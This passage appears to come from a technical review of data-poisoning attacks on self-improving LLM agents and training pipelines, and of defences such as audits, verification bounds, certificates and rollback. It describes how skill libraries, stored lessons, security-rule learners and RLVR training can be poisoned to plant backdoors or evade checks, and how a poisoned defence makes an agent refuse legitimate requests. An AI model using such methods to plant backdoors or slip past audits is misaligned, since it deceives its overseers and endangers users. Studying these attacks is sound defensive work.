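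The earlier attacks did much better in the main comparison, where every attack had to teach the same harmless-looking habits, than in the preliminary test. The attack by Chen and colleagues reached 93.55% on the test where *SkillPoison* reached 95.71%. Much of the improvement probably comes from choosing a habit that contains nothing a safety check would reject.

The attacker also has unusual access, since they choose all 15 records the system uses to build the skill. An ordinary user could contribute their own successful runs but couldn't normally exclude everyone else's. Someone who curates records for a shared skill library could do both.

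On the fragment test, the attack depends heavily on the attached notes, in which the attacker credits the habit with each success and describes how the result would have changed without it. On AutoSkill, the full attack cut accuracy on this test from 94% to 24%, but accuracy was 96% without the notes. Removing only the description of what would have changed cut the attack's success rate from 73.68% to 1.03%. Removing the notes had much less effect on the programming tasks, where accuracy rose only from 44.05% to 45.24%. The attack also relied on choosing runs from several categories of task, and without that step accuracy on the fragment test was again 96%.

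In both *OEP* and *SkillPoison*, the attacker adds commentary that the correctness check doesn't cover. An operator could remove much of the attacker's influence by storing only the verified task, solution and result, but some learners might lose useful explanations.

### Lessons that are harmless one at a time

Several sound lessons can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a shop's assistant learns to find an order from a customer's name, to change the delivery address of an order that hasn't shipped, and to send the confirmation to a new email address. Each lesson helps customers, but together they could let a stranger who knows a customer's name redirect a parcel.

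Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, trained a model to build such combinations. It submits harmless tasks to an agent, reads the lessons the agent stores and chooses further tasks to supply what is missing. In a new session, it makes a harmful request that fits the stored lessons. A separate model checks each task and lesson individually for harmful content.

The attack obtained a harmful answer 86.12% of the time on average, compared with about 62% for the best competing attack, which only rewords the request. The victims used GPT-5-mini or the small Llama-3.1-8B, and the tests covered two systems for storing lessons and two sets of harmful requests.

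Further tests on Llama suggest that the lessons accounted for much of the attack's success. The reworded request alone succeeded only 26–31% of the time, compared with 87–91% for the full attack on the same requests. Using a small fraction of the lessons gave limited success, and the success rate rose faster as the set of lessons neared completion. No single lesson seems to have been decisive.

The attacker must be able to read what the agent learned from their tasks, which some products wouldn't allow. When the attacker couldn't adjust to those lessons, the attack's success rate fell to 63–68%. A defender can still examine the final request, since rewording doesn't change its harmful aim. But an audit of individual lessons may find nothing wrong, even if every judgment is correct.

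### A defence that learns too much from a real attack

Agents can also learn security rules from experience. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that reviews an agent's past runs and writes a new rule when it finds a harmful run. They hid an instruction in content that a workplace chat agent would read. The instruction was to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent obeyed. SED correctly judged the run harmful.

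The right lesson was to refuse membership changes that come from untrusted content. SED could instead learn that membership changes in general are unsafe, and the agent then refused legitimate requests to add or invite people. Over ten runs, the number of these tasks it completed fell from 50 out of 50 to 18. The agent refused at least one legitimate request in every poisoned run. In a second batch of ten runs, it completed 52% of these tasks.

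SED still blocked all 60 attempts to repeat the hidden-instruction attack, and the agent completed all its unrelated tasks. An operator who tested only whether the defence blocked attacks would have found nothing wrong.

One poisoned run was enough, and additional poisoned runs didn't broaden the rule further. During later normal use, the completion rate for legitimate requests recovered to roughly 60–65%, but SED never deleted the rule.

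The attack works only if the agent first follows the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 each resisted all 16 attempts, so SED had no harmful run to learn from. The results also cover only one defence and mostly one kind of task.

A better judge wouldn't have prevented the over-broad rule, because the judge's verdict was correct. Noor and Jiang also tried to corrupt SED more directly in five ways, and all five failed. For example, forged evidence of harm did not fool the judge in any of ten cases. But even without an attacker, the judge sometimes wrongly flagged a legitimate action, such as adding a colleague to a channel, and SED could then learn a needlessly strict rule from the mistake.

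### Correct rewards that plant a backdoor

Weight updates can also teach a model the wrong lesson from a correct verdict. In Khattar and colleagues' experiments, a vote on a maths answer also rewarded the harmful text in the same response. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) showed that a similar attack works in RLVR, where the verifier has the true answers.

One attack added about 200 poisoned prompts to between 8,000 and 13,000 ordinary training tasks and left the verifier unchanged. The prompts were designed so that complying with a harmful request also meant answering a checkable problem, while refusing left the problem unanswered. The verifier therefore rewarded compliance and gave refusals nothing, even though it judged every answer correctly.

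They used GRPO, which scores a response with reward $r_i$ relative to its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}.$$

Suppose two of eight responses comply and answer correctly, and the other six refuse. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. After normalization, each compliant response scores about 1.73 and each refusal about −0.58, so training makes compliance more likely and refusal less likely. If all eight refuse, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The attack therefore works only if the model sometimes complies before training starts.

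Guo and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and coding. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers about 69% of the time on average, compared with about 15% for models trained only on the ordinary tasks. Without the trigger, the two groups differed by less than one point in safety and less than two points in task performance.

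The poisoned prompts contain harmful requests, so a separate content check might catch them. But Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Similarly, *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found that removing the harmful actions from synthetic records of agents' work did not stop training on those records from causing misalignment.

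### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues show that training a test model on a dataset and looking for changes can fail to reveal that the dataset is harmful, because an item's effect can depend on the other items in the training set.

Researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. They kept only properly formatted lists, which contained no German words, and trained a second copy on 5,000 of them. The second copy never answered in German, even when a prompt contained the name.

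Next, they added 100,000 similar lists that the original model had written for other users, without the instruction about German. The trained model then answered in German 72.0% of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, and even a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones answered in German at most 4.0% of the time.

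The effect also appeared with more visible lessons:

- **Bird names.** The poisoned examples answered requests for a bird with real names that are no longer in use. Adding examples with current names raised the share of responses in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt contained the trigger name. Clarke and colleagues found their automatic judge lenient, so the true rates may be lower.
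- **Reward hacking.** The poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grading criteria under an instruction to do so. Training on them alone produced misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, and mixing in normal answers raised this to 15.7%.
- **Digits.** The poisoned images of 0 to 4 carried a patch and a wrong label, so this wasn't clean-label poison. Adding correctly labelled images without the patch raised the trigger's success rate on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

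Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could be the cue for German. The task makes up much more of the input than the name, so linking German to the task takes a smaller change to the model, which training favours. Ordinary conversation doesn't involve the task, so the German doesn't appear there. Clean lists contain the task without German, which makes the name the better predictor.

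They express this with a regression model. The share of the trait that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for closely matched data. With their illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, and 5,000 poisoned examples, $L$ is about 0.03 with no clean data. It rises to 0.37 with 1,000 closely matched clean examples and to 0.76 with 100,000. Unrelated data leaves it at 0.03.

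The experiments broadly fit the formula. The German answers disappeared when general instruction data replaced all the clean number lists. But the formula doesn't explain why a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned the trait from 50,000 or more poisoned lists without any clean ones. The evidence also comes from small models, and most experiments used the same name as the trigger. The optimiser matters too, since the German answers never appeared when Clarke and colleagues used a simpler one.

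### Keeping the conditions and testing the learner

A stored rule does less harm if it includes its conditions, as in "average the speeds only if the car spends equal time at each". But it is hard to know which conditions matter. The original problem also involved a car, whole hours and two particular speeds, and nothing in the record marks the equal times as important. A contrasting case can show that they are.

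Noor and Jiang tested two ways of doing this. One gave SED a matching example of a legitimate request along with the attack. The other checked each new rule before saving it. A model wrote eight legitimate requests similar to the flagged action, and the system tested whether the rule would block them. If it did, SED rewrote the rule, up to twice, while making sure it still caught the original attack. The table shows how many legitimate membership requests the agent completed.

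| Protection | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% |
| Matching legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
| Check on the rule's breadth | 88% | 60% |

Neither change weakened the defence against attacks. The breadth check narrowed nine of ten over-broad rules, but some agents still refused legitimate requests even when their rule stated the right condition, so testing a rule's wording is not enough.

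*OEP* tested similar remedies. When the agent searched for a wider range of cases before saving a rule, the attack's success rate on maths fell from 59.14% to 37.43%. Having several agents debate each rule cut it to 28.86%.

Contrast can help an attacker too. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, the model learned to attach German to the trigger because the clean lists provided a contrast. When the researchers removed the names from all the prompts, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest removing features that identify the source of the data before mixing sources, but they haven't tested this as a defence. A trigger that is part of the task itself would be harder to remove.

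Another approach is to predict what training data will teach and remove examples that may cause misalignment. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tested this on UltraChat, a dataset of conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for training data. In a multiple-choice test of four models, its filtering led to the least added misalignment of the approaches compared, although a simpler classifier tied with it on one model.

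Operators can also test the updated learner before releasing it, which would easily reveal the damage to the GPT-5.4 agent in *OEP*. Suppose the operator gives an agent ten ordinary maths problems and rejects the update if the agent gets fewer than nine right. At the accuracy rates in the table, and if the results are independent, a poisoned agent would pass about once in 10,000 tests, and a clean one would fail about once in 200.

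Smaller or narrower effects need more carefully chosen tests. On AutoSkill, the habit of renumbering rows cut accuracy on programming tasks by 9.5 points, a drop that a test of ten problems could easily miss. SED's over-broad rule didn't affect unrelated tasks, but five tasks about membership and invitations were enough to expose it in every poisoned run. An operator can find such tasks by looking for cases near the edges of what the new rule covers. A backdoor is harder to find this way. Guo and colleagues' poisoned models performed almost exactly like clean ones on ordinary tasks, and the operator wouldn't know which trigger to try.

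## What defences can guarantee

A poisoned learner can pass every test its operator thinks to run. A guarantee has to cover attacks nobody has thought of, so it needs a proof. Every proof rests on assumptions about what the attacker can do and what the operator can observe. In many systems that learn while in use, the operator can see whether the verifier accepted each answer but not whether the answer was right.

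### What the verdicts alone can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that this evidence is too weak for several kinds of guarantee. Suppose a shop wants a program that rounds prices to whole numbers, but the verifier's tests include no price ending in .5. Program A rounds 2.5 up to 3, and program B rounds it to the nearest even number, 2. Both pass. The shop may accept either program, only A, or only B.

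If the model is trained in all three cases with the same starting weights and random choices, it writes the same first program. The verifier returns the same verdict because its tests don't depend on what the shop wants, so the update and the next program are also the same. The same argument applies at every step, so the whole record is identical, including every program, verdict, weight and gradient.

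An alarm that uses only this record must therefore go off in all three cases or in none. If it goes off, it is a false alarm in the case where the shop is happy with either program. If it stays silent, it misses an accepted error in the other two cases. Adding randomness to the alarm doesn't help, because its detection rate will still equal its false-alarm rate.

Suppose the operator learns that one of the programs is wrong and tries to identify it from the record. Any guess is right if the shop wants A and wrong if it wants B, or the reverse. The two error probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more.

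The same problem arises in reducing the errors without identifying them. Suppose the model writes A 60% of the time, B 30% and a failing program 10%, and an adjustment to training changes these shares to 75%, 20% and 5%. The adjustment makes correct programs more common and accepted errors rarer if the shop wants A, but does the opposite if it wants B. No method that relies on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

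Developers often penalise a model for moving away from a trusted earlier version. This does provide a guarantee, but of a different kind. If training starts at the trusted version, with acceptance rate $p_0$ and penalty strength $\beta$, Moya and colleagues' analysis implies that the chance of an accepted error can change by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p_0}{2\beta}}.$$

With $p_0 = 0.7$ and $\beta = 10$, that is about 12 percentage points. But the same limit applies to correct answers, so a penalty strong enough to keep new errors rare also allows little improvement.

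### What outside knowledge changes

The proofs allow for the possibility that any accepted answer is wrong, but operators usually know more than that. If the shop's operator knows that only one way of rounding is right, the record reveals an error, because the verifier has accepted two programs that round 2.5 differently. The operator still can't tell which program is wrong without knowing more, such as that the shop rounds halves to even numbers.

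Helff and colleagues' renaming check for the train puzzles used this kind of knowledge. A monitor that reads a model's code or reasoning may also catch many errors, depending on the task knowledge available to it. The proofs exclude such knowledge by design, but they do show that logging more of the same verdicts cannot replace it.

### Correcting training with audits

An audit adds outside knowledge directly by revealing whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each training step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance rate, which ordinary training follows, and let $h$ be the gradient of the rate of accepted errors. Subtracting a multiple of $h$ would push errors down, but it could push correct answers down too, because the model uses the same weights for both. The researchers therefore remove the part of $h$ that lies along $g$ and subtract only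 the remainder, $h_\perp$:

$$\dot\theta = g - \lambda h_\perp.$$

Because $h_\perp$ is at right angles to $g$, the acceptance rate keeps rising at the same speed at that moment. Accepted answers are either correct or wrong, so whatever the correction takes from the errors goes to the correct answers. The rate of accepted errors changes by

$$\dot p_H = h\cdot g - \lambda\lVert h_\perp\rVert^2.$$

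Errors therefore fall, and correct answers rise, if the correction is larger than $h \cdot g$, the rate at which the verifier's reward alone would increase errors. For example, let $g = (1, 0)$ and $h = (0.5, 0.5)$. Without a correction, errors and correct answers both rise at a rate of 0.5. With $\lambda = 4$, errors fall at a rate of 0.5 and correct answers rise at 1.5. If $h$ pointed in the same direction as $g$, $h_\perp$ would be zero and the correction would do nothing.

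The guarantee assumes exact gradients, error-free audits that cover every accepted error the model might produce, and a verifier that never rejects a correct answer. In practice, an operator can estimate $h$ from random audits. If each accepted answer has a one-in-four chance of being audited, the operator counts each error found four times, which gives the right direction on average. The operator has no such assurance for a category of answer that is never audited, and an attacker who learns of that category can exploit it.

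The researchers tested the correction on the digit-replacement task with the faulty hint, where ordinary training had cut the share of correct answers from 30.5% to 2.2%. The table shows the results with audits.

| Accepted answers audited | Correct after subtracting $h_\perp$ | Correct after subtracting all of $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 97.2% | 98.4% |
| Half | 93.9% | 97.2% |
| A quarter | 95.2% | 96.1% |

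With $h_\perp$ subtracted, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing. Removing the part of $h$ along $g$ helped mainly at the start. A quarter of the way through training with full auditing, the model was right 85.0% of the time when subtracting $h_\perp$ and 65.6% when subtracting all of $h$, but the advantage was gone by the end.

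This was a favourable test because the model often made the same kind of error. If an attacker's error appeared in only one in 1,000 accepted answers, 72 random audits would have about a 93% chance ($0.999^{72}$) of missing it. Random audits work much better against errors that training is making common than against a rare backdoor.

Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, also found that a few checks can go a long way. When a language model trained on arithmetic with an exploitable reward model, its accuracy fell from 82% to 32%. Verifying 5% of its responses raised accuracy to 98%, as high as verifying all of them. Wang's method starts from a predicted outcome $\hat Y$ and corrects it whenever it has a verified outcome $Y$. In its usual form, such an estimate is

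$$\hat Y + \frac{v}{\rho}\,(Y - \hat Y),$$

where $\rho$ is the chance of verification and $v$ is 1 for a verified response and 0 otherwise. At 5%, each mistake found in a prediction counts 20 times. The estimate is right on average even when the predictions are poor, so the model gains nothing on average by fooling the predictor.

The choice of what to check matters too. Wang studied tasks in which success depends on a combination of hidden facts. With four such facts, learning from final outcomes alone required 87 times more resources than checking each fact individually, because an outcome shows only whether the whole combination was right.

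### How many checks a learner needs

Researchers can say how many checks are enough for a much simpler learner. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, a learner repeatedly picks one of $K$ options and sees the reward for that option only. Its regret is the expected reward it misses by not picking the best option every time. Over $T$ rounds, this is

$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr],$$

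where $\mu^*$ is the best option's average reward and $r_t$ is the true reward in round $t$. Good learners keep regret roughly proportional to $\log T$, so their average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

*Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who sees each choice and can change its reward before the learner sees it. Without verification, the attacker can pick a poor option and replace the rewards of all the others with zero. The learner soon stops choosing the others, so the attacker rarely needs to act again. Over $T$ rounds, corrupting a number of rewards proportional to $\log T$ is enough to make the regret of any near-optimal learner grow in proportion to $T$.

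The learner can recover from poisoned rewards if it can verify the true reward in any round it selects. Rangi and colleagues prove that near-optimal regret over $T$ rounds requires a number of verifications proportional to $\log T$, and that this many is enough even if the attacker corrupts all the unverified rewards.

The simplest learner that achieves this verifies every reward until it knows the best option with a chance of error of at most $1/T$. It then picks that option for the remaining rounds and ignores all further rewards, which leaves the attacker nothing useful to corrupt. The number of verified rewards it needs is proportional to

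$$\sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where $i^*$ is the best option and $\Delta_i$ is how much worse option $i$ is on average. For two options 0.1 apart, this sum is about 1,380 for a million rounds and 2,070 for a billion. (The actual numbers are these times a constant.) The learner can't manage with far fewer, because an attacker can make all the unverified rewards uninformative, leaving only the verified ones to tell the options apart.

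With a fixed budget of $B$ verified rewards, regret can be at least a constant times $T\sqrt{K/B}$. This bound applies when the options are so similar that $B$ checks can't tell them apart, so it doesn't contradict the earlier result. With two options and 10,000 checks, $\sqrt{K/B}$ is about 0.014. Each wrong choice then loses little reward, but the learner may keep making it.

The bandit results show that a small number of trusted observations can protect a learner from unlimited corruption if it bases its decisions on them alone. They don't provide an audit budget for a language model, which has a practically unlimited number of possible answers. A continual learner also can't settle on one option forever, because the best choice may change and it would then need new checks.

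### Capping the damage from an attacker who watches

Another kind of guarantee limits the harm that poisoned data can do, without requiring the defender to identify any of it. Bose and colleagues compute such limits, called certificates, for an attacker who sees the learner's state at every step. Hu and Duan showed that in some settings no penalty makes the error vanish, but a certificate can exist even there.

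Each arriving item is the attacker's with probability $\epsilon$, and the attacker must choose it from a permitted set. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm when the learner is in state $\theta$. The defender chooses any function $V$ that gives each state a number, then finds a constant $c$ such that

$$\ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[V(\theta')] - V(\theta) \le c$$

for every state $\theta$ and every permitted poison, where $\theta'$ is the next state. The average harm in the long run can then be at most $c$. To see why, add up the inequality over many steps. The $V$ terms cancel on average except for the first and last, which become negligible after dividing by the number of steps (provided $V$ doesn't grow without limit). Reacting to the learner doesn't help the attacker escape, because the inequality already covers every state and every poison.

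Consider a learner that estimates a value whose true size is 0 by a running average, $\theta' = (1-\eta)\theta + \eta z$. Honest readings $z$ average 0 and have variance $\sigma^2$, poisoned ones can be at most $r$ from 0, and the harm is $\theta^2$. With $V(\theta) = \theta^2/\eta$, a small $\eta$ and the worst permitted poison, the left side of the inequality for positive $\theta$ is approximately

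$$-\theta^2 + 2\epsilon r\theta + \eta\bigl(\epsilon r^2 + (1-\epsilon)\sigma^2\bigr).$$

This is largest at $\theta = \epsilon r$, so

$$c \approx (\epsilon r)^2 + \eta\bigl(\epsilon r^2 + (1-\epsilon)\sigma^2\bigr).$$

If 5% of readings are poisoned, $r = 10$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the certificate is about 0.31. An attacker who always sends a reading of 10 causes average harm of about 0.28, so the certificate is fairly tight here.

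The formula also shows what the designer can change. A stricter filter reduces $r$, and a lower learning rate $\eta$ reduces the second term but slows adaptation. Bose and colleagues choose settings such as the learning rate, the regularisation strength or the shape of added noise by minimising the ordinary loss plus a weighted certificate. Since they can't know the future stream, they average over related datasets. For example, they use other pairs of digits to set up a classifier that separates handwritten ones from sevens.

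The experiments covered estimating averages in 20 dimensions, linear image classifiers, and a linear model that scores chatbot responses for helpfulness or correctness using features from BERT, an older language model. In the image tests, the losses under three kinds of attack stayed below the certificates. Any gap could mean that the attacks were too weak or that the certificate was too cautious.

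Certificates are still far from practical for large models. Finding a good one is a manageable optimisation problem for a linear classifier, but for a large neural network the inequality would have to hold for every possible setting of billions of weights. Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. Their analysis also assumes that honest data keeps the same distribution, which a continual learner can't expect. And a certificate covers only the harm the defender chose to measure. For example, a cap on average error over ordinary inputs doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears in them.

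### Recovering a planted backdoor

Blocking one known trigger may not be enough to stop an attacker from using a backdoor. If the backdoor responds to a writing style or a combination of phrases, the attacker can keep writing new inputs that trigger it. In the worst case, the trigger would work like a digital signature, where only the holder of a secret key can produce valid examples and nobody else can work out the key from seeing them.

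*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that poisoned labels can't install a rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The poisoned data includes labelled examples of inputs that should trigger the behaviour and inputs that should not. If the trained model applies the rule correctly to new inputs, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples can therefore learn it by running the same procedure.

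Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed response to triggers, and the defender used the same number of labelled examples to train another copy to recognise triggers. The table shows accuracy on new inputs when the attacker's data contained 10,000 triggers, where guessing would be right half the time.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's copy |
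|---|---|---|
| Whether the number at one secret position in a list is large | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| A calculation on the whole list with secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| A statistical pattern of words | 90% | 88% |

In the second row, the attacker's models could tell triggers from non-triggers with 82–87% accuracy on their training examples, but that accuracy didn't carry over to new inputs because the models had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

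The proof assumes that the defender has the model's weights, knows the training procedure and can obtain representative triggers. It covers only information that enters through the labels. It does not cover attackers who edit the weights directly, tamper with the randomness in training or optimise the training inputs against a secret key, and it may not cover some clean-label attacks.

Obtaining the triggers is the hard part. Kaneko tested an existing tool that searches for triggers using only the poisoned model. When the trigger consisted of one or two phrases, the examples it found were as useful as correctly labelled ones. With three to eight phrases, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. An attacker who rarely uses the backdoor also leaves few examples to collect after an incident.

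The result means that once defenders have enough examples, no secret key in the poisoned labels can stop them from learning the trigger rule and using it to filter inputs. But the result doesn't help them notice that a backdoor exists, and learning the rule doesn't remove the backdoor from the model.

### Releasing and reversing weight updates

Rollback offers a simpler guarantee, because restoring a saved copy of the weights removes everything that later training put into them, even if no one understands the attack. The saved copy must predate the poison, and the operator must not train on the same poisoned data again, so it helps to log which data went into each update.

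Rollback also discards what the model learned from clean data. If Cursor repeated its five-hour update cycle without a break and discovered an attack a week after it began, it would have to discard about 34 updates or retrain on the data it still trusted.

The difficulty is knowing when to roll back. Pawlak and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence, but only for small image classifiers. Their detector caught bait attacks at a measured rate of 70%. If an attacker used bait attacks on five tasks and the detector caught each one independently at that rate, it would catch all five only about 17% of the time.

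Held-out probes, which are test questions kept out of training, can support a statistical guarantee. If an operator audits $n$ answers to randomly chosen questions and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about $3/n$. With 300 answers, the bound is about 1%. The guarantee applies only to questions like those in the sample, so it doesn't cover inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger. It also applies only to the version of the model tested, so every new version needs its own test.

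In a staged release, operators give an update to a small group of users first and watch for problems. This limits how many people a bad update can reach, but some harm may still occur before anyone notices. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) makes this point about systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will respond to an action. An operator can compare those predictions with what actually happens, but only once the poisoned model is in use.

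There is little direct evidence on how well staged release works against poisoning. Cursor's live comparison measured whether users preferred an updated model, not whether the update resisted an attack. A small trial can also miss rare behaviour. If an update misbehaves once in 10,000 sessions, a trial of 1,000 sessions has about a 90% chance of missing it. An attacker who controls the trigger can avoid exposing the behaviour during the trial by waiting until the update has reached everyone.
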